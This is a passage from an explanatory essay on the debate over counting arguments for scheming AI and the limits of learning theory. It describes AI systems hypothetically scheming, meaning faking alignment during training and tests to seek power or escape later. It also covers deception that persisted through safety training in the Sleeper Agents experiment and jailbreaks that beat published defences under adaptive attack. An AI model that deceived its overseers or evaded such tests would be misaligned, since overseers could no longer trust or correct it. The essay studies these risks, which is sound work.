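Each argument persuaded 55 people at some point in the conversation. People who rejected the alignment argument often said that normal AI development would solve the problem, that testing would catch failures, or that alignment need not be perfect. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. The most common objections to the instrumental argument were the ones LeCun had made in 2019, that designers would not choose such an objective and that humans or other AI systems would provide oversight. The failure of learning theory is not among the common reasons for rejecting either argument. A rare mention could have been missed, because one person did most of the labelling of the transcripts and some of the categories were very mixed.

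Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, and turned the top nine into statements for respondents to rate. The share who agreed was:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
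| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. None of the nine statements that respondents rated is about theory's track record. A respondent who held that view could have expressed it only in the optional free answers, and none of the answers that Field published mentions it. One respondent complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Two others objected to forecasts that extend a trend line into the future, but such forecasts extrapolate from data, which is nearly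 the opposite of a pessimistic theorem.

The two studies are not independent, since Field's list of objections came from Gates's interviews. Also, only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. The research group AI Impacts ran much larger surveys, and Field reports that about 40% of their respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. Those surveys help less here because, according to Field, earlier surveys did not examine the beliefs behind skepticism.

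### Theorists, practitioners and cohorts

Gates's interviews allow a rough comparison between theorists and practitioners. The table gives the share of people in some research areas who never accepted each argument. Shermohammed's analysis took the areas mainly from researchers' Google Scholar profiles, and each group has 9 to 26 people.

| Area | Never accepted the alignment argument | Never accepted the instrumental argument |
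|---|---|---|
| Inference | 12% | 22% |
| Safety of current systems and related topics | 18% | 29% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 32% |
| Mathematics or theory | 56% | 44% |
| Computer vision | 57% | 47% |
| Language processing | 58% | 45% |

If success without guarantees had taught people to dismiss warnings, deep learning researchers should have been more dismissive than theorists. They were less dismissive, but the order reverses when people are grouped by how they described their own work in the interview. By that grouping, 55% of deep learning researchers and 44% of theorists never accepted the alignment argument. Computer vision fits the hypothesis better, because deep networks had their first great success there and its researchers were among the most skeptical. Grouped by self-described area, they were also the least likely to have heard of AI safety.

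The test by cohort is harder to set up, because the hypothesis does not clearly predict which cohort should be most dismissive. It could be researchers trained before 2012, who saw their textbooks contradicted, or those trained after 2016, who learned about the contradiction as students and may have absorbed the lesson more thoroughly. Of Gates's interviewees for whom the analysis had dates, half had started their doctorates within the previous six years, so in 2016 or later. The analysis found no significant correlation between acceptance of either argument and years since starting a doctorate.

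In the 2024 lecture, Isola told students that the generalization of deep networks is one of the biggest open questions in the field, without drawing a lesson about pessimists.

Field's survey also raises doubts about how many practitioners could have learned the lesson in detail. Among all respondents, 43% had never heard of the term "empirical risk minimization" or had only heard of it, as had 26% of academics. The term means picking the function with the lowest training error, the method that classical bounds were built to analyse. People can know that big networks don't overfit without knowing the term, but someone who has not met the theory is unlikely to have drawn conclusions from the way its bounds failed.

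### Opposite conclusions from the same history

The people who saw the theory's failure most closely disagree sharply about AI risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. LeCun's is 0%, Geoffrey Hinton's is about 50%, and the AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy put it close to 100%. LeCun and Hinton both defended neural networks when they were out of favor and later saw them succeed, so that shared history cannot explain why their estimates are so far apart.

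Yoshua Bengio co-wrote Arpit's 2017 study of memorization. (His brother Samy co-wrote the random-label paper.) In the 2019 debate, Yoshua expected that dangerously capable machines would not arrive soon and thought researchers might well solve the problem. By 2023 he was warning publicly of catastrophe, which is the opposite of the change the hypothesis predicts.

Field cites *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*. Hinton and Bengio wrote it with others who knew the episode first hand, including David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, who also worked on Arpit's study, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, whose textbook contains a standard form of the no-free-lunch theorem.

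Zico Kolter, who showed the limits of uniform convergence with Nagarajan, also studies adversarial robustness, meaning whether a network stays correct on every input within a small distance of a given one. This is a worst-case question about inputs. Finding that one kind of worst-case analysis could not explain generalization did not stop him from working on another. Kolter also chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. That role shows that he takes severe risks seriously enough to oversee them, but not how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

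Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet, the network that began the deep learning boom in 2012. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Ilya Sutskever*), he recalled a theory that a network with more data than parameters will not overfit, and called it "very incomplete" because networks with less data than parameters don't overfit either. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). The interview, on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ilya Sutskever*), covers how to make sure that AGI goes well. A company's name is weak evidence of its founder's beliefs, but Sutskever clearly does not treat concerns about the safety of advanced AI as a false alarm.

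*Why AI risk might be solved* reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano does not consider the lack of a known solution to the alignment problem strong evidence that the problem is impossible. His view resembles the lesson of the vacuous bounds, which is that the lack of a useful bound was not evidence that large networks would fail. Yet *The Economics of p(doom)* puts Christiano's p(doom) at about 50%, the same as Hinton's.

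These are a few famous people, and thousands of ordinary researchers could still have become more likely to dismiss warnings. But if watching the theory fail had a strong effect of this kind, it should be easiest to see in those who watched most closely.

### Other sources of skepticism

Field attributes much of the skepticism to unfamiliarity. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. People already worried about AI are also more likely to read the safety literature. Reading a short passage about AI during the survey hardly changed respondents' views.

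Some well-informed people are skeptical of the arguments themselves. Rohin Shah, who has worked on AI safety since 2017 and leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, told the podcast host Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's.

Many researchers dislike speculation about systems that do not yet exist. Several of Gates's interviewees who did not want to work on alignment said they would first need to see examples of the problem in current systems. The theory's record could contribute to this attitude, but so could the ordinary practice of judging ideas by benchmark scores. Researchers who trust only measurements should distrust reassuring theories as well as alarming ones, whereas the hypothesis predicts a particular distrust of pessimism. Neither Gates nor Field asked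 questions that could distinguish between the two explanations.

Skeptics sometimes argue from past failed predictions. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a forum discussion of a 2023 public debate, one observer, writing without notes, recalled that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell seemed to dismiss AI risk as "ungrounded speculation" because past fears had been overblown. This is the closest parallel to the hypothesis in these sources, but the failed predictions are popular fears about technology, not theorems about learning.

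The survey gives little support to the idea that commercial interest explains doubts about catastrophic risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents in industry rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 3.57 on average, academics at 3.27 and safety researchers at 1.57. The averages suggest that only 14 respondents worked in industry and 7 in safety research, so the gap of 0.3 between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. Industry respondents were also less inclined than academics to say that safety work wastes time. Companies may still influence which views their employees express in public, which an anonymous survey would not detect.

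Expected timelines are a better-supported explanation for skepticism about these warnings. The 42% who called AGI too far away to worry about outnumber any group that could have been citing theory, and Field found that people who held this belief tended to hold the other skeptical ones too. In Gates's interviews, people who thought AGI would never happen were less likely to accept the alignment argument. Among the rest, those who expected it in 50 to 200 years accepted the argument less often than those who expected it either earlier or later.

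Field writes that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 significantly changed how experts saw progress towards human-level AI. In a 2023 interview, Shah said that people who now felt AGI might arrive fairly soon had become somewhat more receptive to arguments about risk. Learning theory's record on deep networks did not improve between 2021 and 2023, so it cannot explain why they became more receptive.

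## Does the overfitting episode refute the argument that training would produce scheming AI?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope set out to refute an argument by Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether an advanced AI might perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability at about 25%, assuming that the AI is somewhat more capable than a human, pursues goals coherently, understands that it is in training, and was trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

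Suppose an AI wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible over the long run. If it performs badly in training, training will change it, and the new version may no longer care about paperclips. It therefore has a reason to do whatever training rewards until it can act freely, and so does an AI that wants staples. Carlsmith doubts that this strategy would always work, because training may keep changing an AI's goals no matter how well it performs.

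### Paperclips, staples and gold coins

Carlsmith illustrates the counting argument with an AI that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training pushes it to perform well. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well here, such as wanting gold coins within the episode, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and would collect the coins as a means to that end. So among the AIs that get high reward, there are in some sense more possible schemers than non-schemers. The strict version of the argument concludes that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

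Carlsmith does not put most weight on the strict counting argument, because it depends on treating training like a random draw. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but people build working cars anyway. Someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat at a Mexican restaurant in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

He also gives a numerical example in which there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 steps are enough to cancel the schemers' advantage in numbers. A large training run may take more than a million steps, so this would be about 0.01% of the run. Training will select against schemers in this way only if something about non-schemers improves its results.

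The version that persuades Carlsmith is what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a strong account of why training would avoid schemers. The argument relies on the number of goals but doesn't convert it into a probability. Carlsmith calls the argument "unprincipled and informal", and worries that he may find it convincing partly because the people around him take scheming seriously. Still, in his closing section, *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, he writes that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers comes down to some version of it.

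### The addition problems

In February 2024, Belrose and Pope replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and we should expect training to produce one. The parody follows the same steps as Carlsmith's strict argument but reaches a false conclusion.

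Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function can assign any of the sums to each pair, so the number of possible functions is 19,999^100,000,000, which has about 430 million digits. The training set contained 992 problems. Requiring a function to answer those correctly removes only about 4,267 digits from that count, so the number of functions that fit the training data still has about 430 million digits.

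Only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 of the functions that fit the training data can add well enough to get more than half of the other problems right, a share too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute. A function picked at random from those that fit would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, the same rate as guessing. This is the averaging behind the no-free-lunch theorem, applied to arithmetic. Yet networks trained on this task do generalize. The parody also implies that wider networks should do worse, since they can express more of the bad functions, but with suitable settings they usually do better and never do worse.

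Networks can express functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope show this with the experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to behave that way. Ordinary training does not find such functions.

The parody targets the old forecast of overfitting rather than the generalization bounds, which were never forecasts. It fairly reconstructs how people reasoned. Belrose and Pope quote a popular 2006 textbook as saying that "almost all" polynomials that pass through every data point are terrible at predicting new points.

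Belrose and Pope also parody the hazy version of the counting argument. In the parody, there seem to be lots of ways for a network to overfit badly and still perform well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Many researchers once found this persuasive. Belrose and Pope conclude that, without counting arguments, there is little reason to expect scheming to arise on its own, and put the probability at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

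### Equal chances for which outcomes?

They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all outcomes when we have no reason to favor any of them. The rule works for the number a die shows because people design dice to land on each face equally often. It fails if we apply it to the die's orientation, since dice almost never come to rest on a corner. And if the only outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", the rule gives every event a 50% chance. They quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who says that probably the most common response to such paradoxes is to declare the principle false.

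*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, uses a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand to explain the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a chord drawn at random, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Choose the two endpoints at random. If one is at a corner of the triangle, the other must land on the third of the circle between the other two corners, so the probability is 1/3.
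- Choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it. The point must lie in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. It must lie in a smaller circle with a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

The answers differ because each method treats a different set of outcomes as equally likely. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

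Likewise, nearly all the functions that fit a network's training data are bad, but most of the weight settings that fit the data may still be good, since the regions around good solutions seem to be vastly larger than those around bad ones. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made this the main point of a companion essay, published in March 2024 and inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's. He argued that counting functions is the mistake, and that a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the space of weights leads to scheming, which is much harder and which nobody has done.

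Turner's claim covered only language models that learn to predict text and then receive light training on human feedback. The essay excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own, and it did not argue that making AI safe is easy. Carlsmith's 25% estimate is for a goal-directed model trained on long tasks. When a commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. The two estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to, and the exclusion of autonomous systems matters more now that companies run AI agents on long tasks.

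The parallel with overfitting would break if it made sense to count goals but not functions. Huemer suggests restricting the principle of indifference to whatever is most basic in an explanation. If an AI had a "goal slot", a separate part whose contents could change while the rest of the system stayed the same, then its goal would explain its behavior, and one might count goals but not functions. Belrose and Pope reply that nothing in training would favor such a part, because a system that can pursue any goal must store a lot of information it doesn't need for its task. In their view, an AI learns many habits that suit different contexts, and "goal" is our summary of the resulting behavior.

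John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected that evolution also shaped organisms as whole systems, and they turned out highly modular. Carlsmith pointed out that people do represent goals explicitly, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York. These replies show that separable goals are possible, but not that goals are equally likely, so the strict argument would still fail even if there were a real goal slot.

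### Bob's weekend

In his reply, Carlsmith agreed that his reasoning would have given real weight to overfitting before anyone had tested large networks, but denied that this was unreasonable. He argued that a sensible expectation turned out to be wrong, and that this doesn't settle whether training would produce scheming AI as long as we don't know what training favors.

Carlsmith returns to Bob, who lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, we should give a high probability to Bob having eaten Chinese food on Saturday. We then learn that Bob went out the week before, in a city with 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and played golf. Carlsmith is not sure this should change our guess about Saturday's dinner much.

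A small calculation suggests that our confidence should fall somewhat. Suppose we start out undecided between two views, that Bob picks a venue at random or that he picks a type of venue, with each of the three types equally likely. The chance of Chinese food is then 62%. Golf had a 9% chance on the first view and 33% on the second, so the golf outing makes the second view more likely and lowers the chance of Chinese food to 46%. The loss of confidence is real but far from a refutation, and the numbers depend on the two views we started with.

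Networks have avoided severe overfitting many times, but this is mostly evidence that training is biased against overfitting. It bears on scheming only if the same bias would also steer training away from schemers. Turner, Belrose and Pope think something like this is true, because overfitting and scheming both concern how networks generalize beyond their training data. Carlsmith replied that they had not identified the shared bias. If training favors simplicity, for example, we have to ask whether schemers are simple.

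He also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 people is a murderer, and we know nothing more, it seems reasonable to give each resident about a one in 1,000 chance of being the murderer. Belrose has said that indifference reasoning is inappropriate in general and planned an essay on it. But the murder case is easier than the AI case because everyone agrees that the things to count are people. There is no agreed list of goals, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the space of possible goals is not well defined.

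The parody is a weaker objection to the hazy argument than to the strict one, because the hazy argument relies on our lacking an explanation of why training would avoid the bad outcome. For overfitting, researchers eventually found part of one in training's bias toward simple functions. This makes it more plausible that a similar explanation exists for scheming, which should lower the probability of scheming somewhat, but it doesn't tell us what that explanation is.

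Belrose and Pope argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make it hard for them to carry out the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply on subtle signs that it can now escape. Their essay treats these points only briefly and promises a fuller account later. Carlsmith welcomed this kind of evidence and said that, if it held up, it would matter more than any counting argument.

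### Counting programs

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, agreed that counting functions is wrong but said that he had never done it. He argued that a proper count predicts both that networks generalize and that they may scheme.

Hubinger counts programs. As in the compression bounds, he weights each program by the probability that fair coin tosses would spell it out, but here the tosses continue forever. If a program needs n particular bits at the start, that probability is 2 to the power −n, because all later bits are free. Suppose the data lie on a straight line. A program that draws the line might need 50 bits, while one that memorizes the points and does something arbitrary elsewhere might need 100. The memorizer could do many different things elsewhere, but the bits that specify them are also free in the shorter program, so they give the memorizer no advantage.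 The line is therefore 2 to the power 50 times more likely. On this account, Belrose and Pope's parody is wrong because they count the memorizer's free choices but not the line's.

Hubinger then applies the same method to goals. If an honest AI and a schemer need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, they differ only in their goals. Suppose the right goal takes 100 bits to specify, while a schemer takes 60 bits to specify that it has some long-term goal and 70 more to specify which one. Any particular schemer then takes 130 bits and is about a billion times less likely than the honest AI. But every choice of the last 70 bits produces a schemer, so only the first 60 count, and schemers as a group are about a trillion times more likely than the honest AI.

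The method withstands the parody because it predicts generalization and can still predict scheming. Hubinger argued that deception might be likely precisely because models prefer simple patterns to memorization. But that prediction of scheming depends on the assumption that it takes fewer bits to have some long-term goal than to have the right one, and nobody has measured either number. If the right goal took 50 bits, the honest AI would be about a thousand times more likely than all the schemers combined. Hubinger also said that the model's neat division into knowledge, planning and goal was not very realistic.

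Carlsmith gives a reason to think the difference is small. An advanced AI of either kind must already understand concepts such as honesty, human values and reward, so its goal only has to point to one of them. Pointing to one concept among a million takes about 20 bits, so a schemer's advantage could be at most about a million to one, and by his rough estimate 20 steps of gradient descent could cancel it. He also guesses that this advantage is outweighed by the extra thinking a schemer must do, such as checking for chances to escape. How much training would penalize that thinking is uncertain, and he allows that the penalty might be too small to matter.

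Belrose gave Hubinger two answers. The first was that the coin-tossing rule is not a form of indifference, because it strongly favors short programs. Belrose acknowledged that this is partly a dispute about words, but it shows that the argument's conclusion depends on assumptions about simplicity rather than on counting. The second was that the rule belongs to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and that no real computer can carry out. Training a network is very different, because it adjusts the weights of a circuit of fixed size. Hubinger replied that the rule was only a convenient illustration, that a better model of training could replace it, and that he was happy to count settings of the weights. But he added that nobody understands them well enough to do so effectively.

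*Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical paper, supports part of Belrose's criticism. It discusses an attempt to explain deep networks' success by comparing their preference for simplicity to Solomonoff's, and concludes that identifying such a preference "can only be a starting point". Wentworth, who also believes a corrected counting argument works, said researchers do not yet understand networks' preferences well enough to formalize the argument. The parody doesn't work against the corrected versions, but they currently rest on guesses about simplicity.

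Hubinger also cited his own experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, which trained language models to behave deceptively and then gave them standard safety training. The deceptive reasoning disappeared in small models but persisted in large ones. Hubinger first said that this disproved the idea that training naturally removes deception, then conceded that "disprove" was too strong. Turner objected that the researchers had deliberately trained the models to deceive, so the result is weak evidence about whether deception would arise on its own.

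### Who deserves credit for avoiding overfitting?

Another commenter argued that overfitting is a bad precedent because people had already solved it. The first attempts to train networks presumably went wrong in many ways, and engineers kept the methods that worked, but nobody has yet had the chance to do the same for scheming.

The record supports this only in part. Large networks generalized even when Zhang and colleagues turned off the usual aids, so engineers did not need a special remedy. But design mattered a great deal. Inception generalized much better than the plain networks, and engineers could tell which design was better because they had test images.

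Belrose and Pope don't deny that people's choices played a part. They had written that deep learning is "strongly biased" towards generalizing the way humans want, or else it would not be economically useful. A critic compared this to saying that the laws of ballistics bias projectiles towards their targets, or else weapons would not be useful, when projectiles hit targets because people have learned to aim. One of the two answered that networks generalize well partly because people designed good architectures, and partly because networks work on similar principles to brains and share a world with people. The critics then gave their most damaging reply, that engineers judge architectures by measures such as the error on held-out data, and a scheming AI could do well on all of them.

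### A test that a schemer would pass

Researchers know that the addition network does not overfit because they tested it on new addition problems. A network that had memorized the 992 examples would have failed almost all of them. If researchers give an AI new tasks to find out whether it is scheming, a competent schemer and an honest AI will both do well, so someone who thought the chance of scheming was 25% before the test should still think so afterwards. Carlsmith makes this a central reason for concern, since schemers would pretend to be aligned on tests meant to reveal their motives.

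So the success of large networks is much weaker evidence about scheming than about overfitting. A schemer, unlike an overfitted network, has learned general skills that carry over to new problems. An honest AI has learned them too, and the two differ in why they use them.

Engineers could discard designs that overfit, but they cannot discard schemers by the same method. Training cannot remove them either once an AI understands its situation, because a successful schemer earns the reward. Before that point, training does penalize goals that lead an AI to sacrifice reward. Scheming is still detectable in principle. Carlsmith's report suggests looking inside the network, setting traps that offer a false chance to escape, and studying small models that researchers have made to scheme on purpose.

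None of this repairs the strict counting argument. The parody works if there is even one case where most of the possible outcomes are bad but the actual outcome is good, and overfitting is such a case. So the fact that most of the options are bad does not by itself make a bad outcome likely. But a weak argument can still have a true conclusion, and showing that scheming is improbable requires evidence that training avoids it.

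Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1% therefore goes much further than their parody. Going from Carlsmith's 25% to 0.1% cuts the odds by a factor of more than 300. Dropping the counting argument can undo only the increase it produced, and Carlsmith's estimate also draws on other considerations, such as the possibility that gradient descent turns an honest AI into a schemer because that is the easiest way to raise its reward. Belrose and Pope think most of these rely on indifference too, and Carlsmith partly agrees. But one commenter who found both counting arguments weak still rejected the 0.1%, because training might reward scheming directly when developers make mistakes. Others noted that job applicants and politicians often misrepresent their motives to get ahead. Turner answered that the human comparison helps only if AI develops the same kind of reasoning, which is the point in dispute.

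### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Later work has shifted from counting arguments towards asking which solutions training tends to produce. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) treats deceptive alignment, its term for a closely related danger, as a question about these inductive biases. It rates one route to deception "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the biases and on how people use the system. That range includes both Carlsmith's estimate and a much lower one.

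*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argued that networks' preference for simplicity could cause problems. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so even if the training data point to exactly the right behavior, a network may settle on a simpler rule that fits the data closely. On this view, the same preference that kept large networks from overfitting could lead them to learn the wrong rule when the right one is complicated. The paper claims that this can happen but leaves open how often it would.

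The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought a version of the old argument to a wider public. Its online answers say an AI might pursue something other than what its developers trained it for because there are "many ways to perform well in training". In a later exchange under Belrose and Pope's essay, a commenter who takes the danger seriously objected that this explanation would also rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants. The commenter cited an agent that had learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin it was supposed to collect was always on the right. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games fixed the problem, although countless strange rules would have fitted those games too. Another participant replied that this agent could not have schemed, and that an AI capable of scheming could perform well in training with almost any goal.

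Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the book's argument to the creationist claim that proteins could not have evolved because almost all sequences of amino acids are useless. Evolution modifies working proteins, which resemble one another, rather than drawing sequences at random. Developers likewise start from existing systems and from data that people produced, so Gyges thinks we can infer little about the minds they will build from the number of possible minds.

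This is a strong reply to anyone who infers doom from the size of the space of minds, but a weaker one to Carlsmith, who counts only the models that already perform well in training. Natural selection tests what a protein does in the body, and a useless protein fails that test. A schemer would actually behave well in training, and its difference from a non-scheming model would appear only later.

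*Counting arguments in AI safety* argues, against Belrose and Pope, that counting arguments provide some evidence, but that this evidence gets weaker the further the count is from how developers actually train AI. In the comments, an opponent argued that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable way of counting, and that changing this would require building in very specific information. The author replied that perhaps almost none of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse produce one with legs, and yet evolution produces legs easily. The author argued that nobody really knows whether training can be as reliable at producing AI that doesn't kill people.

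## Which worst-case arguments does the failure touch, and which does it leave standing?

The success of large networks counts against one worst-case claim, that we can treat training as if it returns the worst function in its hypothesis class. Researchers also make worst-case claims about inputs, about data sources and about situations that training did not cover. Experiments have tested each of these separately, with different results.

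### Training does not look for the worst function

Ordinary training on real data almost never produces the functions that make a uniform convergence bound so large. So an argument that relies only on the existence of bad functions deserves little weight. This applies equally to the strict counting argument about scheming and to the old prediction that deep networks would overfit.

Anyone who searches for networks that fit the training data but fail on new data can still find them, as Huang, Emam and colleagues did by altering the training loss. Deep learning's track record is evidence about ordinary training, in which nobody is trying to produce such a network.

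### Small changes that fool an accurate network

The claim about inputs has fared differently. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched by computer for a tiny change that would make it answer wrongly. For every network and every image they tried, the search found a change people could hardly see. AlexNet labelled one set of altered photographs as ostriches, although a typical pixel had changed by less than two of its 255 brightness steps. They called these altered inputs adversarial examples.

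Their tests on handwritten digits show how much such a change differs from random noise. Two small networks fitted all their training images and misclassified about 1.6% of new ones. On a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused almost no errors on the training images. The changes the search found averaged only about 0.06 in size but caused an error on every image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet about half of the answers were still right.

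Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called these changes "intentionally worst-case perturbations" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and argued that networks are vulnerable to them because they behave much like linear models. A linear model adds up a contribution from every input number, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. Suppose all the weights have the same size and each input number moves by one small unit. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves by about 55 units, the square root of 3,072. If every change pushes the total the same way, it moves by 3,072 units. Random changes would reach a tenth of that less than twice in a hundred million tries.

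Many of the altered images also fooled networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained with other settings or on entirely different examples, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. The main difference from overfitting is that training normally returns functions with adversarial examples, while it avoids the many functions that overfit badly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) claims, as its title indicates, that most convolutional networks have this weakness.

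Learning theory's bounds concern only average error, so they never ruled out weak points in a network that does well on average. Finding such weak points does contradict the idea that a good average shows a network has none.

More than a decade of work on defences has reduced the problem but not removed it. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, attackers may change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Under such attacks, an undefended network gets essentially no test images right. The best-ranked network in 2024 got about 74% right under attack and about 94% without one.

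Language models have a similar weakness. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. In the original tests, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original tests had used a fixed collection of attacks, which turned out to be poor evidence of how the defences would handle an attacker who adapts to them.

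### When the data source changes

Generalization bounds don't cover a change of source after training, although such changes matter a great deal to people who use the models.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets to match the originals as closely as they could. They used the same image collections, the same kinds of search terms and the same instructions for the people who checked the labels. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. A ResNet with 110 layers dropped from 93.5% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10. The old and new CIFAR-10 test sets are both large enough to measure its accuracy to within about two points, so chance cannot explain the drop.

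Recht and colleagues traced the drop to the difficulty of the images. When they kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, the models almost exactly matched their original ImageNet accuracies. An unintended difference in data cleaning had lowered accuracy by roughly five years' worth of progress.

But the losses followed a pattern. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. For a model with 82.9% old accuracy, this formula gives 71.8%, and the model scored 72.2%.

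Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how common such patterns are, using more than 3,000 trained models. The standard theory for a change of source has the form

|accuracy on the old source − accuracy on the new source| ≤ d,

where d measures how different the two sources are. One choice for d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the sources give to any event. If d is 0.2, a model with 95% accuracy could have anything from 75% to 100% on the new source. If the two sources never produce the same image, d is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

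The measurements were far more orderly than this. Miller and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on data from the new source against its accuracy on data from the old one, using a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. For 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on a newer version of the data set, a straight line accounted for 99.5% of the variation. Lines also fitted well for satellite photographs from later years (98.4%) and for wildlife photographs from cameras in new places (88.1% for networks first trained on ImageNet). Deep networks, nearest-neighbour rules and kernel models fell on the same lines. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

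One exception was recognising tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training images and whose staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on the new one. Much of this spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. A developer with data from only the training hospitals could not have told which of these models would work on the new one.

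D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that this problem is widespread. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently elsewhere. To test for this, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in training.

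Fifty copies of a ResNet trained on ImageNet averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies that seem identical on the test set could easily differ by five points on pixelated images, a quarter of their average accuracy there. Accuracy on the ordinary test set did not help predict which copies would do well on the corrupted images.

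Medical models varied in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the seed for the final stage of training. The versions performed similarly on the types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on a new type. Such systems are meant to help clinics with few doctors, which may well use different cameras. In a similar test of a model for skin conditions, they found more variation among versions for some skin types. They call this result exploratory, and for most skin types the differences could be due to chance.

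Miller's regular lines and D'Amour's irregular copies are compatible. Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from weak to strong, and over that range a better model is usually better everywhere. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost identical test scores, for which the line predicts almost identical results. The remaining differences are scatter around the line, which is large on some kinds of data.

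The copies came from ordinary training, with no search for a bad seed, so these are also not worst-case results. All the copies generalize well in the sense that the bounds were meant to explain, so the success of large networks is not evidence against this kind of failure.

### The right skills with the wrong goal

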